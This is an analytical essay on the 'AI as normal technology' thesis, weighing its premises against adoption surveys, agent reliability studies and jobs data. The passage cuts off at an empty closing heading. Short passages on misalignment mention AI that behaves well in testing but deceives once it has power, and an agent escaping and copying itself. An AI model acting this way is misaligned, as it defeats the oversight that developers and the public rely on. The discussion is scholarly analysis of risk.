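# Slow diffusion and institutional adaptation as premises of the "AI as normal technology" case

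## The argument, its premises and its conclusions about risk

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence is a powerful tool whose effects will unfold over decades, as those of electricity and the internet did, and that people can keep it under control without drastic measures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out this view in an essay of the same name, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 14 April 2025. The essay opposes what they call the superintelligence view, the expectation that AI may soon far exceed human abilities and escape human control. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on that expectation, had come out earlier that month.

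By "normal" the authors mean that AI does not need a category of its own, not that its effects will be minor. They compare it to electricity and expect it to bring many of the troubles that came with earlier technologies, including inequality. Their essay describes present-day AI, predicts its foreseeable future and recommends how to treat it. They offer it as a worldview and as the median outcome, without probabilities, which makes it hard to confirm or refute as a whole, though its parts are easier to test.

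If the effects of AI take decades, legislators, regulators and professions can respond to each harm as it appears, and the case for restricting who may build powerful models weakens. Relying on this approach could leave a society unprepared if the effects come sooner.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt their stages from the classic theory of how innovations spread. Invention is the development of a new AI method or capability, such as the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Innovation is turning it into a usable product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use that product, and diffusion is its spread through society, along with any changes in organisations, norms and laws it requires. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law in which creating the next language model is invention, building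 a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduce their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain connects gains in AI capability to effects on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Individuals, firms and governments can therefore intervene at many points along the chain. The guide appeared in September 2025, just after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users and sent new readers to the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood the essay, because its case for slow change never depended on capabilities having stopped improving. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against their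 case.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls anything that slows the passage from capability to effect a "speed limit", and identifies such limits at every stage. For invention, it mentions the cost of hardware and the tendency of AI researchers to crowd around popular ideas. It gives these limits little weight, which is fortunate for its argument because capabilities have kept rising quickly.

Innovation is slower because a product has to work outside the laboratory. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop of trial and improvement for more than two decades, since errors on a public road can kill. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, divided the delay into two parts. Developers must wait for data from real use, and people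 may be unwilling to be test subjects. Much of what a system would need to learn is also tacit knowledge that employees have but nobody has written down, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each sector or even in each organisation.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) compared models that three leading AI companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy on the test tasks rose sharply in that period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Two agents with the same 70% accuracy score can differ greatly in their usefulness to a buyer. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a firm can give it only those tasks. An agent that fails unpredictably three times in ten on every task is close to useless for unattended work.

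Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models were released, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 introduced a switch that chose the model automatically. At least one barrier that looked like human habit was therefore a matter of product design, and a single release removed most of it.

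The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan thinks comparable reorganisation around AI takes decades, and as of July 2026 it had not really started even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

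For uses in which errors are dangerous, the authors cite a survey they conducted with colleagues. It listed about 50 ways in which institutions predict individuals' behaviour to make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these institutions relied on simple statistical models that are decades old. This is good evidence about courts, agencies and insurers, which have to justify their decisions, but weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot about chest pain or a debt, since nobody has to approve that use.

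### Four premises

Narayanan and Kapoor do not lay out their case as a list, but four separable claims carry most of it:

1. Slow diffusion: AI takes decades, not years, to enter consequential uses across the economy.
2. Institutional adaptation: laws, regulators, professions and organisations change in time to keep the harms within bounds.
3. Harm at deployment: harm comes from putting AI to use, not from developing it.
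4. No outclassing: AI acting alone will not become far more capable than people who use AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" recognizes that slow diffusion does not ensure institutional adaptation, though readers often conflate the two. It discusses the pacing problem, the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern, and says this would trouble regulators even if AI spread no faster than it does now. Its example of a failure is social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more engaging, the harms were hard to trace to any one product, and regulators were slow to act.

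The two premises are also in tension. Slow-moving organisations are one reason to expect AI to spread gradually, but the same slowness in legislatures makes rules come late, which undermines the premise that institutions will adapt. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the authors describe American government as held back by decades of accumulating veto points and procedure, and they call its record on preparing for AI harms underwhelming. They seem to regard institutional adaptation as an achievable goal that governments should work for, which makes it a weaker forecast than slow diffusion.

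The claim that harm arises at deployment sounds almost like a truism, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many readers take it as one. But "deployment" can mean releasing a model, which can take a day, or building it into the work of a hospital or bank, which can take years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call deployment in the first sense instantaneous. The premise therefore implies a delay of decades only for harms that depend on models being built into work across an organisation. A harm that requires only access to a model is delayed only until the model is released.

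"AI as Normal Technology" gives partly conceptual reasons for its claim that AI will not outclass humans. It rejects the picture of intelligence as a single scale with insects at one end, humans somewhere along it and superintelligent machines far beyond. It argues that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that humans have gained power through tools and knowledge while their biology has hardly changed. It treats AI as another of these tools, so an improvement in AI also increases what people equipped with AI can do. On this view, the right comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI.

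"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that machines can leave humans behind where speed decides the result, as in chess, but considers such tasks rare. To make this claim testable, it predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The self-interest condition narrows the second prediction considerably. The paper discounts experiments in which AI persuades someone to give a small bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. An AI that surpassed skilled human persuaders at ordinary tasks would therefore not contradict the prediction, though it would weaken the broader idea that human performance in such fields is already near its ceiling.

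### What follows for each kind of risk

The table sets out the essay's main conclusions and the premises that Narayanan and Kapoor invoke for each.

| Subject | Conclusion | Premises invoked |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | Gradual, and at different times in different sectors | Slow diffusion; no outclassing |
| Accidents | Developers and deployers can prevent most of them, with regulation to fill the gaps | Harm at deployment; institutional adaptation; no outclassing |
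| Arms races | A problem of particular sectors, which regulators can solve | Institutional adaptation; slow diffusion |
| Misuse | The main defences belong outside the model | Harm at deployment; institutional adaptation |
| Misalignment | Catastrophe is a speculative risk | No outclassing; harm at deployment; slow diffusion |
| Systemic harm | Inequality, job loss and the like deserve more attention than catastrophe | Harm at deployment |
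| Policy | Build resilience and avoid restricting who may have powerful AI | Harm at deployment; institutional adaptation |

Of these conclusions, the economic one depends most directly on slow diffusion. The authors grant that methods may improve suddenly, but argue that firms gain nothing until someone has built products and the firms have reorganised around them. Their argument about jobs adds that when machines take over a task, its cost and value fall, and people move to tasks that machines do not yet perform. They predict that much of the remaining work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. That prediction fails if AI can learn the new tasks as fast as people can, so here too they need the claim that AI will not outclass its users.

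"AI as Normal Technology" is optimistic about accidents because a firm whose AI fails loses money, and because engineers already know many ways to keep an unreliable system in check. Auditors can examine a system before release. Monitors can call in a human when the system behaves oddly, fail-safes can return it to a safe state, and access controls can deny it data or tools its task does not require. The paper also names exceptions. Competition may be so fierce that firms neglect safety. A single company may be so large that its failure would do immense damage before market penalties could take effect. An AI agent may escape from an obscure operator and copy itself, a case the paper treats under misalignment.

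Narayanan and Kapoor use "arms race" to mean a contest in which companies or governments deploy ever more powerful AI without adequate oversight because they fear losing to a less careful rival. They point to American steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and early aviation companies, which all neglected safety while others suffered the consequences. These races ended once regulation made the companies bear those consequences themselves. The examples show that regulation can end such a race, but they offer less reassurance that it will do so quickly, since Narayanan and Kapoor date the mining race to the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. For competition between countries, they argue instead that a badly run AI application mostly hurts the country that deploys it. They compare this to nuclear technology, where countries raced to build weapons but not power plants. They exclude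 military AI from the analysis.

Misuse differs from the other risks because somebody intends the harm. "AI as Normal Technology" doubts that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, because the model often lacks the information to determine what a request is for. The same persuasive email may serve a marketing campaign or a phishing attack. The paper therefore favours downstream defences, placed where the damage would occur, such as mail filters and safer browsers against phishing, and screening of orders for dangerous biological materials. These defences work only if the people responsible for them strengthen them in time, and only if AI helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers. The conclusion about misuse therefore depends on an assumption about the offence-defence balance that none of the four premises covers.

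A misaligned AI acts against the intent of its developer or user even though nobody meant harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophic misalignment speculative, by which they mean that it may be zero and that research can help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or one, and further measurement settled which. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation will remove the uncertainty.

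"AI as Normal Technology" then argues that the risk from misaligned AI is small because organisations will not hand important decisions to a system that has not proved itself on lesser ones. They would quickly stop using a robot that broke traffic laws or stole in order to fetch paperclips faster. This is a convincing reply to the worry that machines will follow instructions too literally. It does not address a system that behaves well during testing and badly once it has power, as the authors acknowledge. They discuss such deception separately, note that researchers have already observed some of it in leading models, and call it an engineering problem. They expect developers, who can use AI and inspect a model's internals, to keep up with the model's capacity to deceive, which again assumes that AI will not outclass humans. The argument about proving systems on lesser decisions first also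 assumes that organisations extend trust slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic about systemic harms. They list entrenched discrimination, large job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, and they recall the harsh conditions and upheaval of the Industrial Revolution. People and organisations cause these harms by pursuing their own interests, and AI amplifies the harm. Slow diffusion is no reassurance about these harms, and the authors do not claim that it is.

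Because they locate harm at the point of use, they favour resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it, and reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may build or obtain powerful AI. Most of the measures they list, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whichever worldview is correct. Others, such as open release of powerful models, would spread the means of defence if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend going ahead with these too, but cautiously and with readiness to change course.

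### The conditions the authors state

Narayanan and Kapoor have said on several occasions what could make them wrong, and their statements differ. In the 2025 essay, their argument for slow effects holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". A laboratory discovery would not change how fast hospitals, courts and factories reorganise. They were more careful about the pace of adoption. In discussing arms races, they granted that regulation might be harder for AI if adoption is so rapid that regulators cannot intervene until it is too late. They had seen no such case in consequential tasks, and they named the adoption rate of new applications as a key thing to watch.

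In a footnote to the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. They do not expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside its technical design. Elsewhere in the guide, they add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

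Narayanan and Kapoor give the most explicit condition in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article they wrote with three opponents who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. The article defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, operate autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do as well as they do, but faster and cheaper. All five agree that AI will be a normal technology before that point, and that things will not be normal if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. For Narayanan and Kapoor, that would be a world in which their view had failed or was no longer useful. The reason is connected to their argument about jobs, since strong AGI would be better than displaced workers at moving on to new tasks.

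This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, which developers can reach only through long interaction with the real world and not by scaling up a model in the laboratory. If strong AGI arrives that gradually, their framework might remain useful throughout. Only a fast arrival would refute it, and their premises give them reason not to expect one. *AI 2027* does expect a fast arrival, and its authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

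In the same article, both camps agree that a rapid rise in capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret inside a company. They argue that secrecy would prevent oversight and coordination. Their agreement is in some tension with the claim that harm arises at deployment. There could still be a long causal chain between capability and harm, but outsiders would need to know what is happening at the start of that chain, well before any customer receives a product.

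The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but not their account of risk, and in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he asked whether AI is a normal technology at all. In their 2026 reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentioned above, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the two accounts always had different foundations. The labour argument rests on diffusion, while the argument about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance and on society's ability to build resilience. They say that an attacker can cause harm without any slow process of organisational adoption, that AI may upset the balance in cybersecurity, and that they do not expect a smooth transition by default. A decades-long timetable for economic change is therefore no reassurance about cyberattacks. The guide had already separated economics from safety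 in much the same way, basing the safety case on the claim that people can control AI systems without first solving the problem of aligning them.

Narayanan makes the broadest qualification in the July keynote, where he calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gives recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. In the same talk he denies that any laboratory milestone, including self-improvement, would suddenly put everyone out of work. The two statements are consistent if he means that the framework would stop applying after a discontinuity, but that self-improvement alone will not cause one. Still, "unless and until" is more cautious than the "even if" of fifteen months earlier. The published description of The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan released on 9 October,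 adds no further condition. It presents AI as similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that a road map exists.

### Fast diffusion, capability jumps and the time left to respond

Fast diffusion and a capability jump are different departures from the course that "AI as Normal Technology" expects. Fast diffusion would mean that AI enters consequential uses within a few years instead of decades. A capability jump would mean that AI becomes much more capable within months, whether or not organisations have adopted it. Either could happen without the other. Today's models could spread through medicine and finance in three years without improving, or a company could build a far stronger model that hardly anyone outside it uses. Fast diffusion would contradict the premise of slow diffusion and put institutional adaptation under strain. A capability jump would not formally contradict either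 premise, but it would bear on whether AI will outclass its users and how much harm can occur before organisations adopt it.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the strain on institutions. Suppose that adoption of an AI application follows a logistic curve, the S-shape common in studies of how technologies spread, which is slow at first, steep in the middle and flat near the end. Suppose also that regulators notice a harm once 10% of potential users have adopted the application, and that a rule takes five years from then to have any effect.

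On a logistic curve, the odds of adoption (the ratio of users to non-users) grow by a constant factor each year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. If the rise from 10% to 90% takes *T* years, the odds grow by a factor of 81 to the power 5/*T* in five years. If *T* is 20, that factor is 3, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, and adoption is 25% when the rule takes effect. If *T* is 4, the factor is 243, so the odds reach 27 to 1, and adoption is about 96%.

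| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Adoption when the rule takes effect, if regulators notice at 10% | The same, if they notice at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 71% |

In the slow case the rule shapes a practice that three-quarters of potential users have not yet adopted, while in the fast case it has to change what nearly everybody already does, and firms and people who have come to depend on the practice will resist. The last column bears on the essay's recommendation that governments treat gathering evidence as a policy goal in its own right. Noticing the harm at 1% adoption instead of 10% helps a great deal when diffusion is slow. It helps much less when diffusion is fast, and regulators would also have to shorten the five years. If they noticed the harm at 10% in the four-year rise, they would have one year to act before adoption reached 25%.

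The total harm grows less steeply than these percentages suggest. If each year's harm is proportional to the number of users, the fast case causes about three and a half times as much harm during the five-year wait as the slow one. That is a serious difference, but one of degree. The model also leaves out responses that are faster than regulation. Courts can award damages, and a developer can change an AI model for all its users in a day, which was never possible with factory machinery.

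All of this assumes that harm rises with the number of users. That is reasonable for accidents, job losses and most systemic harms, but not for deliberate attacks. One attacker with access to a capable model can do harm as easily at 1% adoption as at 96%, and the target's defences at the time limit the damage.

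## Generative AI at work

### Factory electrification

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for gradual economic effects is the electrification of factories. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite the economist Paul David's finding that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882.

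A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, which drove the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners at first replaced only the steam plant and saw no substantial gain in efficiency. Electricity, unlike steam, could deliver power wherever a machine needed it, and the gain came when owners used this to arrange machines along a production line in the order of the work. This required redesigning the building, the organisation of the work and the methods for controlling it. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, which called for different hiring and training, and Narayanan also counts new labour laws among the changes. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in each industry had to find it by experiment.

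People in the AI industry often describe agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, as drop-in replacements for employees. Narayanan replies that drop-in replacement failed with electricity.

The analogy with electrification holds only in part. A firm that wants AI to draft its reports has no belts to remove or building to replace. It should still need to experiment with new ways of working, but the forty years that electrification took do not show how long such experiments would have taken on their own. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, which corresponds to 1886 if we count from the opening of Edison's station. Weak effects on productivity today fit the electrical precedent, but they also fit a forecast of a sharp rise in 2028. Better evidence is how fast the use of AI is growing, how much work it reaches and whether anyone has started to reorganise around it.

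### How many people, and how much of their work

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay draws on an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The survey also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults within three years of its first mass-market version. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that people could try a chatbot for free, whereas they had to buy an expensive computer. They thought generative AI might well have spread more slowly than the computer if measured by hours of use.

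The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have repeated the survey every quarter since then, each time with about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. Their summary, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), reports that 62% of adults used generative AI in May 2026 and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. It also gives the share of adults using it in August 2024 as 45%, not the 40% in the essay, so comparing the 2026 figure with the essay's will overstate the growth.

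The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports, from the same survey, that AI assisted with 4.1% of work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The later figure is about two and a half hours in a forty-hour week, averaged over all workers.

Well over half of American adults took up generative AI within three and a half years of ChatGPT's release, so diffusion is fast when measured by the number of users. Measured by hours of use, it has barely started. User counts include everyone who has started using the technology, which is free and takes a minute. Hours of use are a better test of the claim that economic effects will be gradual, because they measure how much work has changed, which is closer to what moves wages and output.

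Most of the growth in hours has come from new users. Between the same two quarters, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing hours by users gives a rough estimate of the share of work hours each weekly user spent using AI, which rose from about 14.5% to about 16%. If people were rebuilding their jobs around AI, this share should be rising faster.

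Workers in the survey estimated that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours at the start of the period and 2.2% at the end. The latest figure comes to a little over two hours a week for each worker who used AI that week. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports answers in the same range from a separate government survey. A quarter of those who had used AI at work that week said it saved them less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours. Both surveys rely on workers' guesses about their own time, and the time saved does not necessarily lead to extra output.

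For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which ones they did and which they did with AI. They describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. But no task in the study had more than 70% of the people who do it using AI, and fewer than 3% of tasks had more than half. Two people with the same job and duties often differ in whether they use AI at all.

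Some gaps between predicted and actual AI use look like the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. One score, based on how much of an occupation's work a language model could in principle help with, predicts that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI. Only 16.8% do, and Bick and colleagues point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Among special education teachers (70.9%) and even laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49.0%), use is about twice what the scores predict. The economists think this is because people who decide for themselves how to do their work find uses that nobody forecast. If so, the barrier in many offices is a lack of permission, which a manager can fix faster than a legislature can change a privacy law.

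They also found that workers with at least six months' experience of AI use it for more of their tasks. They infer that people make the effort to learn it once and then benefit on other work, and they expect people to use it more over time. The 6.3% figure is therefore likely to rise.

AI companies also publish evidence from logs of conversations with their chatbots. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with such data for Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and found that no two of the four sources agreed closely on which tasks AI is used for (every correlation was below 0.4). Logs are hard to interpret because they rarely reveal the user's occupation. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers, presumably because a lawyer editing a contract and a scientist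 editing a paper both look like editors. Logs also exclude people who do not use the product, so they cannot establish how far AI has spread.

### Firms

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, which alone raised the share to 17.3%. The share has since risen to 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's regularly updated copy of the official series.

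The question changed again when a presidential executive order led the Bureau to ask firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, with no visible break in the series. But International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms were now unsure of their answer, a higher share than before, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

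By Willison's averages, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, against 23.3% of firms with one to four. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of workers whose employer uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper based on answers from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms used AI but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. It also found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Adoption at the firm level is thus widespread but shallow, as in the factory that installed a new motor but kept its old belts.

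Other measures are far higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI service in September 2026, according to the Ramp AI Index, which estimates adoption from company spending. The index misses free tools and AI built into other software, and it does not measure how much firms use the services they pay for. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes a Federal Reserve staff note that compared three surveys from late 2025: 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. These figures can all be true because a large company counts as one firm but employs thousands of workers, and whoever fills in the survey for it may not know how those workers use chatbots.

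Firms' stated plans have predicted their AI use well so far. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with this. The following winter, firms expected the rate to reach 22% within six months, and by July it was about 21.5%. These figures show no sign of a sudden rush that surprised managers, although use in October was slightly higher than firms had expected in the spring.

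### The pace of growth

The table compares the five series on a common scale. Its last column shows how long each would take to go from 10% to 90% if it followed the S-shaped curve from the earlier example and kept its recent pace.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) | 11 |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% (August 2024) | 45% (May 2026) | 15 |
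| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter 2026) | 16 |
| Work hours assisted | 4.1% (third quarter 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter 2026) | 17 |
| Firms using AI in any function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 9 |

These figures are rough, and the one for firms rests on less than a year of data. Still, they differ less than the gap between 62% of adults and 6.3% of hours would suggest. Generative AI gained its first users extremely quickly, but since 2024 the number of users and the hours of use have grown at similar, moderate rates. Nine to seventeen years is faster than electrification but much slower than the few years that fast diffusion would mean.

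The projection depends heavily on the choice of curve, however. On the S-curve, AI would assist with half of all work hours by about 2036, while a straight line through the same two figures reaches half around 2061. Seven quarters of data are too few to distinguish between the two curves, and many manual jobs may never get near half. A new kind of product, most likely coding agents, could also speed up adoption.

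### Software development

Programmers adopted AI earlier and more fully than almost anyone. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, about 80% of computer programmers use generative AI for their work, as do 87.3% of computer and information research scientists. The survey counts any use, whether a programmer asks a chatbot about an error message or has an agent build a whole feature. Handing over whole pieces of work is less common, at least across the workforce. Epoch AI, a research organisation, surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 and found that about one in five delegates tasks to AI.

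In his July keynote, Narayanan said that programmers began with "vibe coding", describing what they want and accepting more or less what the agent writes. They found that this is a poor way to make software that other people depend on, and now use agents in a more disciplined way. He divides a software engineer's work into three layers. Deciding covers finding out what customers need, writing the specification and planning. Executing covers coding and debugging. Delivering covers testing, maintaining the software, fitting it into customers' systems and understanding it well enough to answer for it. Agents reduce the work of executing, which he estimates was only about a third of the total to begin with.

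If executing takes a third of an engineer's time and an agent makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30 of the original time, or 70%, and the engineer gets through about 1.4 times as much work. Even if executing took no time, the engineer would get through only 1.5 times as much. Narayanan thinks the true gain may be smaller, because faster coding creates more code to specify, check and maintain, which seems to increase the work of deciding and delivering.

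The argument depends heavily on the estimate of one third and on the assumption that agents do not affect the other two layers. Agents can already write tests and draft specifications, but they cannot easily take over accountability, partly because employers and customers want a person to answer for the product.

For his claim that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, Narayanan relies on Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from his own group at Princeton. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored them on twelve measures of reliability, which they grouped under four headings:

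- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, such as one against deleting data, and how bad the result is.

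Their measure of consistent outcomes quantifies the earlier contrast between two agents with 70% accuracy. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average this over all tasks. The agent that always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while the one that succeeds 70% of the time on every task scores 0.4², or 0.16. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would otherwise get a high average.

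Narayanan reported in his keynote that overall reliability had improved by only five to ten percentage points. Models from the leading companies had similar results, so reliability's lag behind accuracy was not specific to one company.

It is doubtful whether a gap of that size still exists. The study appeared in February 2026 and Narayanan presented the results in July, so they do not cover the models released in the autumn. Part of the gap has to close as models improve, because the consistency score cannot fall below (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is average accuracy. That floor is 0.16 at 70% accuracy but 0.81 at 95%, so a benchmark cannot show much inconsistency in a model that completes nearly all of its tasks. The gap could persist on harder tasks, or in the other measures, such as whether the agent recovers when a tool breaks or detects when it has failed. The figure of five to ten points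 is best read as a finding about models up to the first half of 2026.

Unreliable agents are also easier to use in programming than in most other work, because tests catch many of their errors and a programmer can easily discard a bad attempt and run the agent again. Few other occupations have similar ways to catch and undo mistakes, which helps explain why programmers are ahead in adopting AI and makes them a doubtful guide to how fast other workers will follow. Narayanan similarly says that, for now, an agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated and suitable for high-stakes work, but not all three.

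Narayanan speculates that firms may one day have software written in-house for each team instead of buying a product that millions share, which could leave software companies with little to do. Nobody is close to such a reorganisation of software work, which would be the equivalent of the production line.

### Jobs

The evidence that has drawn the most attention comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), revised in August. They use records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in the sample each month. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up, and divide them into five groups from least to most exposed.

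The sample shows no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable shortfall.

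The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and base pay has hardly changed. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment has held steady or grown in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Whether AI is the cause remains open, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts, not causal estimates. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version came out in August 2025. That explanation has weakened because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and the gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Other doubts are harder to dismiss. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat around the time of the pandemic, before ChatGPT. The effect shrinks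 when the researchers account for differences in education between occupations. It is also weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs. And because the study ranks occupations, not employers, it cannot show that the firms hiring fewer graduates are the ones using AI. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, others have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain, which makes it less likely that a quirk of the ADP sample is the whole explanation.

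Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of the firms actively use AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives themselves use AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

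The Census Bureau asked firms a similar question in the winter of 2025–26. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% saw no change in their total employment because of AI, 2.3% saw an increase and 2.0% saw a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, although far fewer firms used AI then.

These results are more compatible than the headlines suggest. An executive whose company hires eight graduates instead of ten would probably not report a change in headcount in a survey, and young people in exposed occupations are too small a group to shift total employment. For the economy as a whole, the conclusion that effects are gradual has held up so far. If AI does explain the Stanford finding, it reveals a weakness in the electrical precedent. Factory owners had to rebuild before they gained anything, but a firm can stop recruiting junior staff without reorganising.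 It may even do so before it has put AI to use, because it expects to need fewer people soon.

### If diffusion is fast, or capabilities jump

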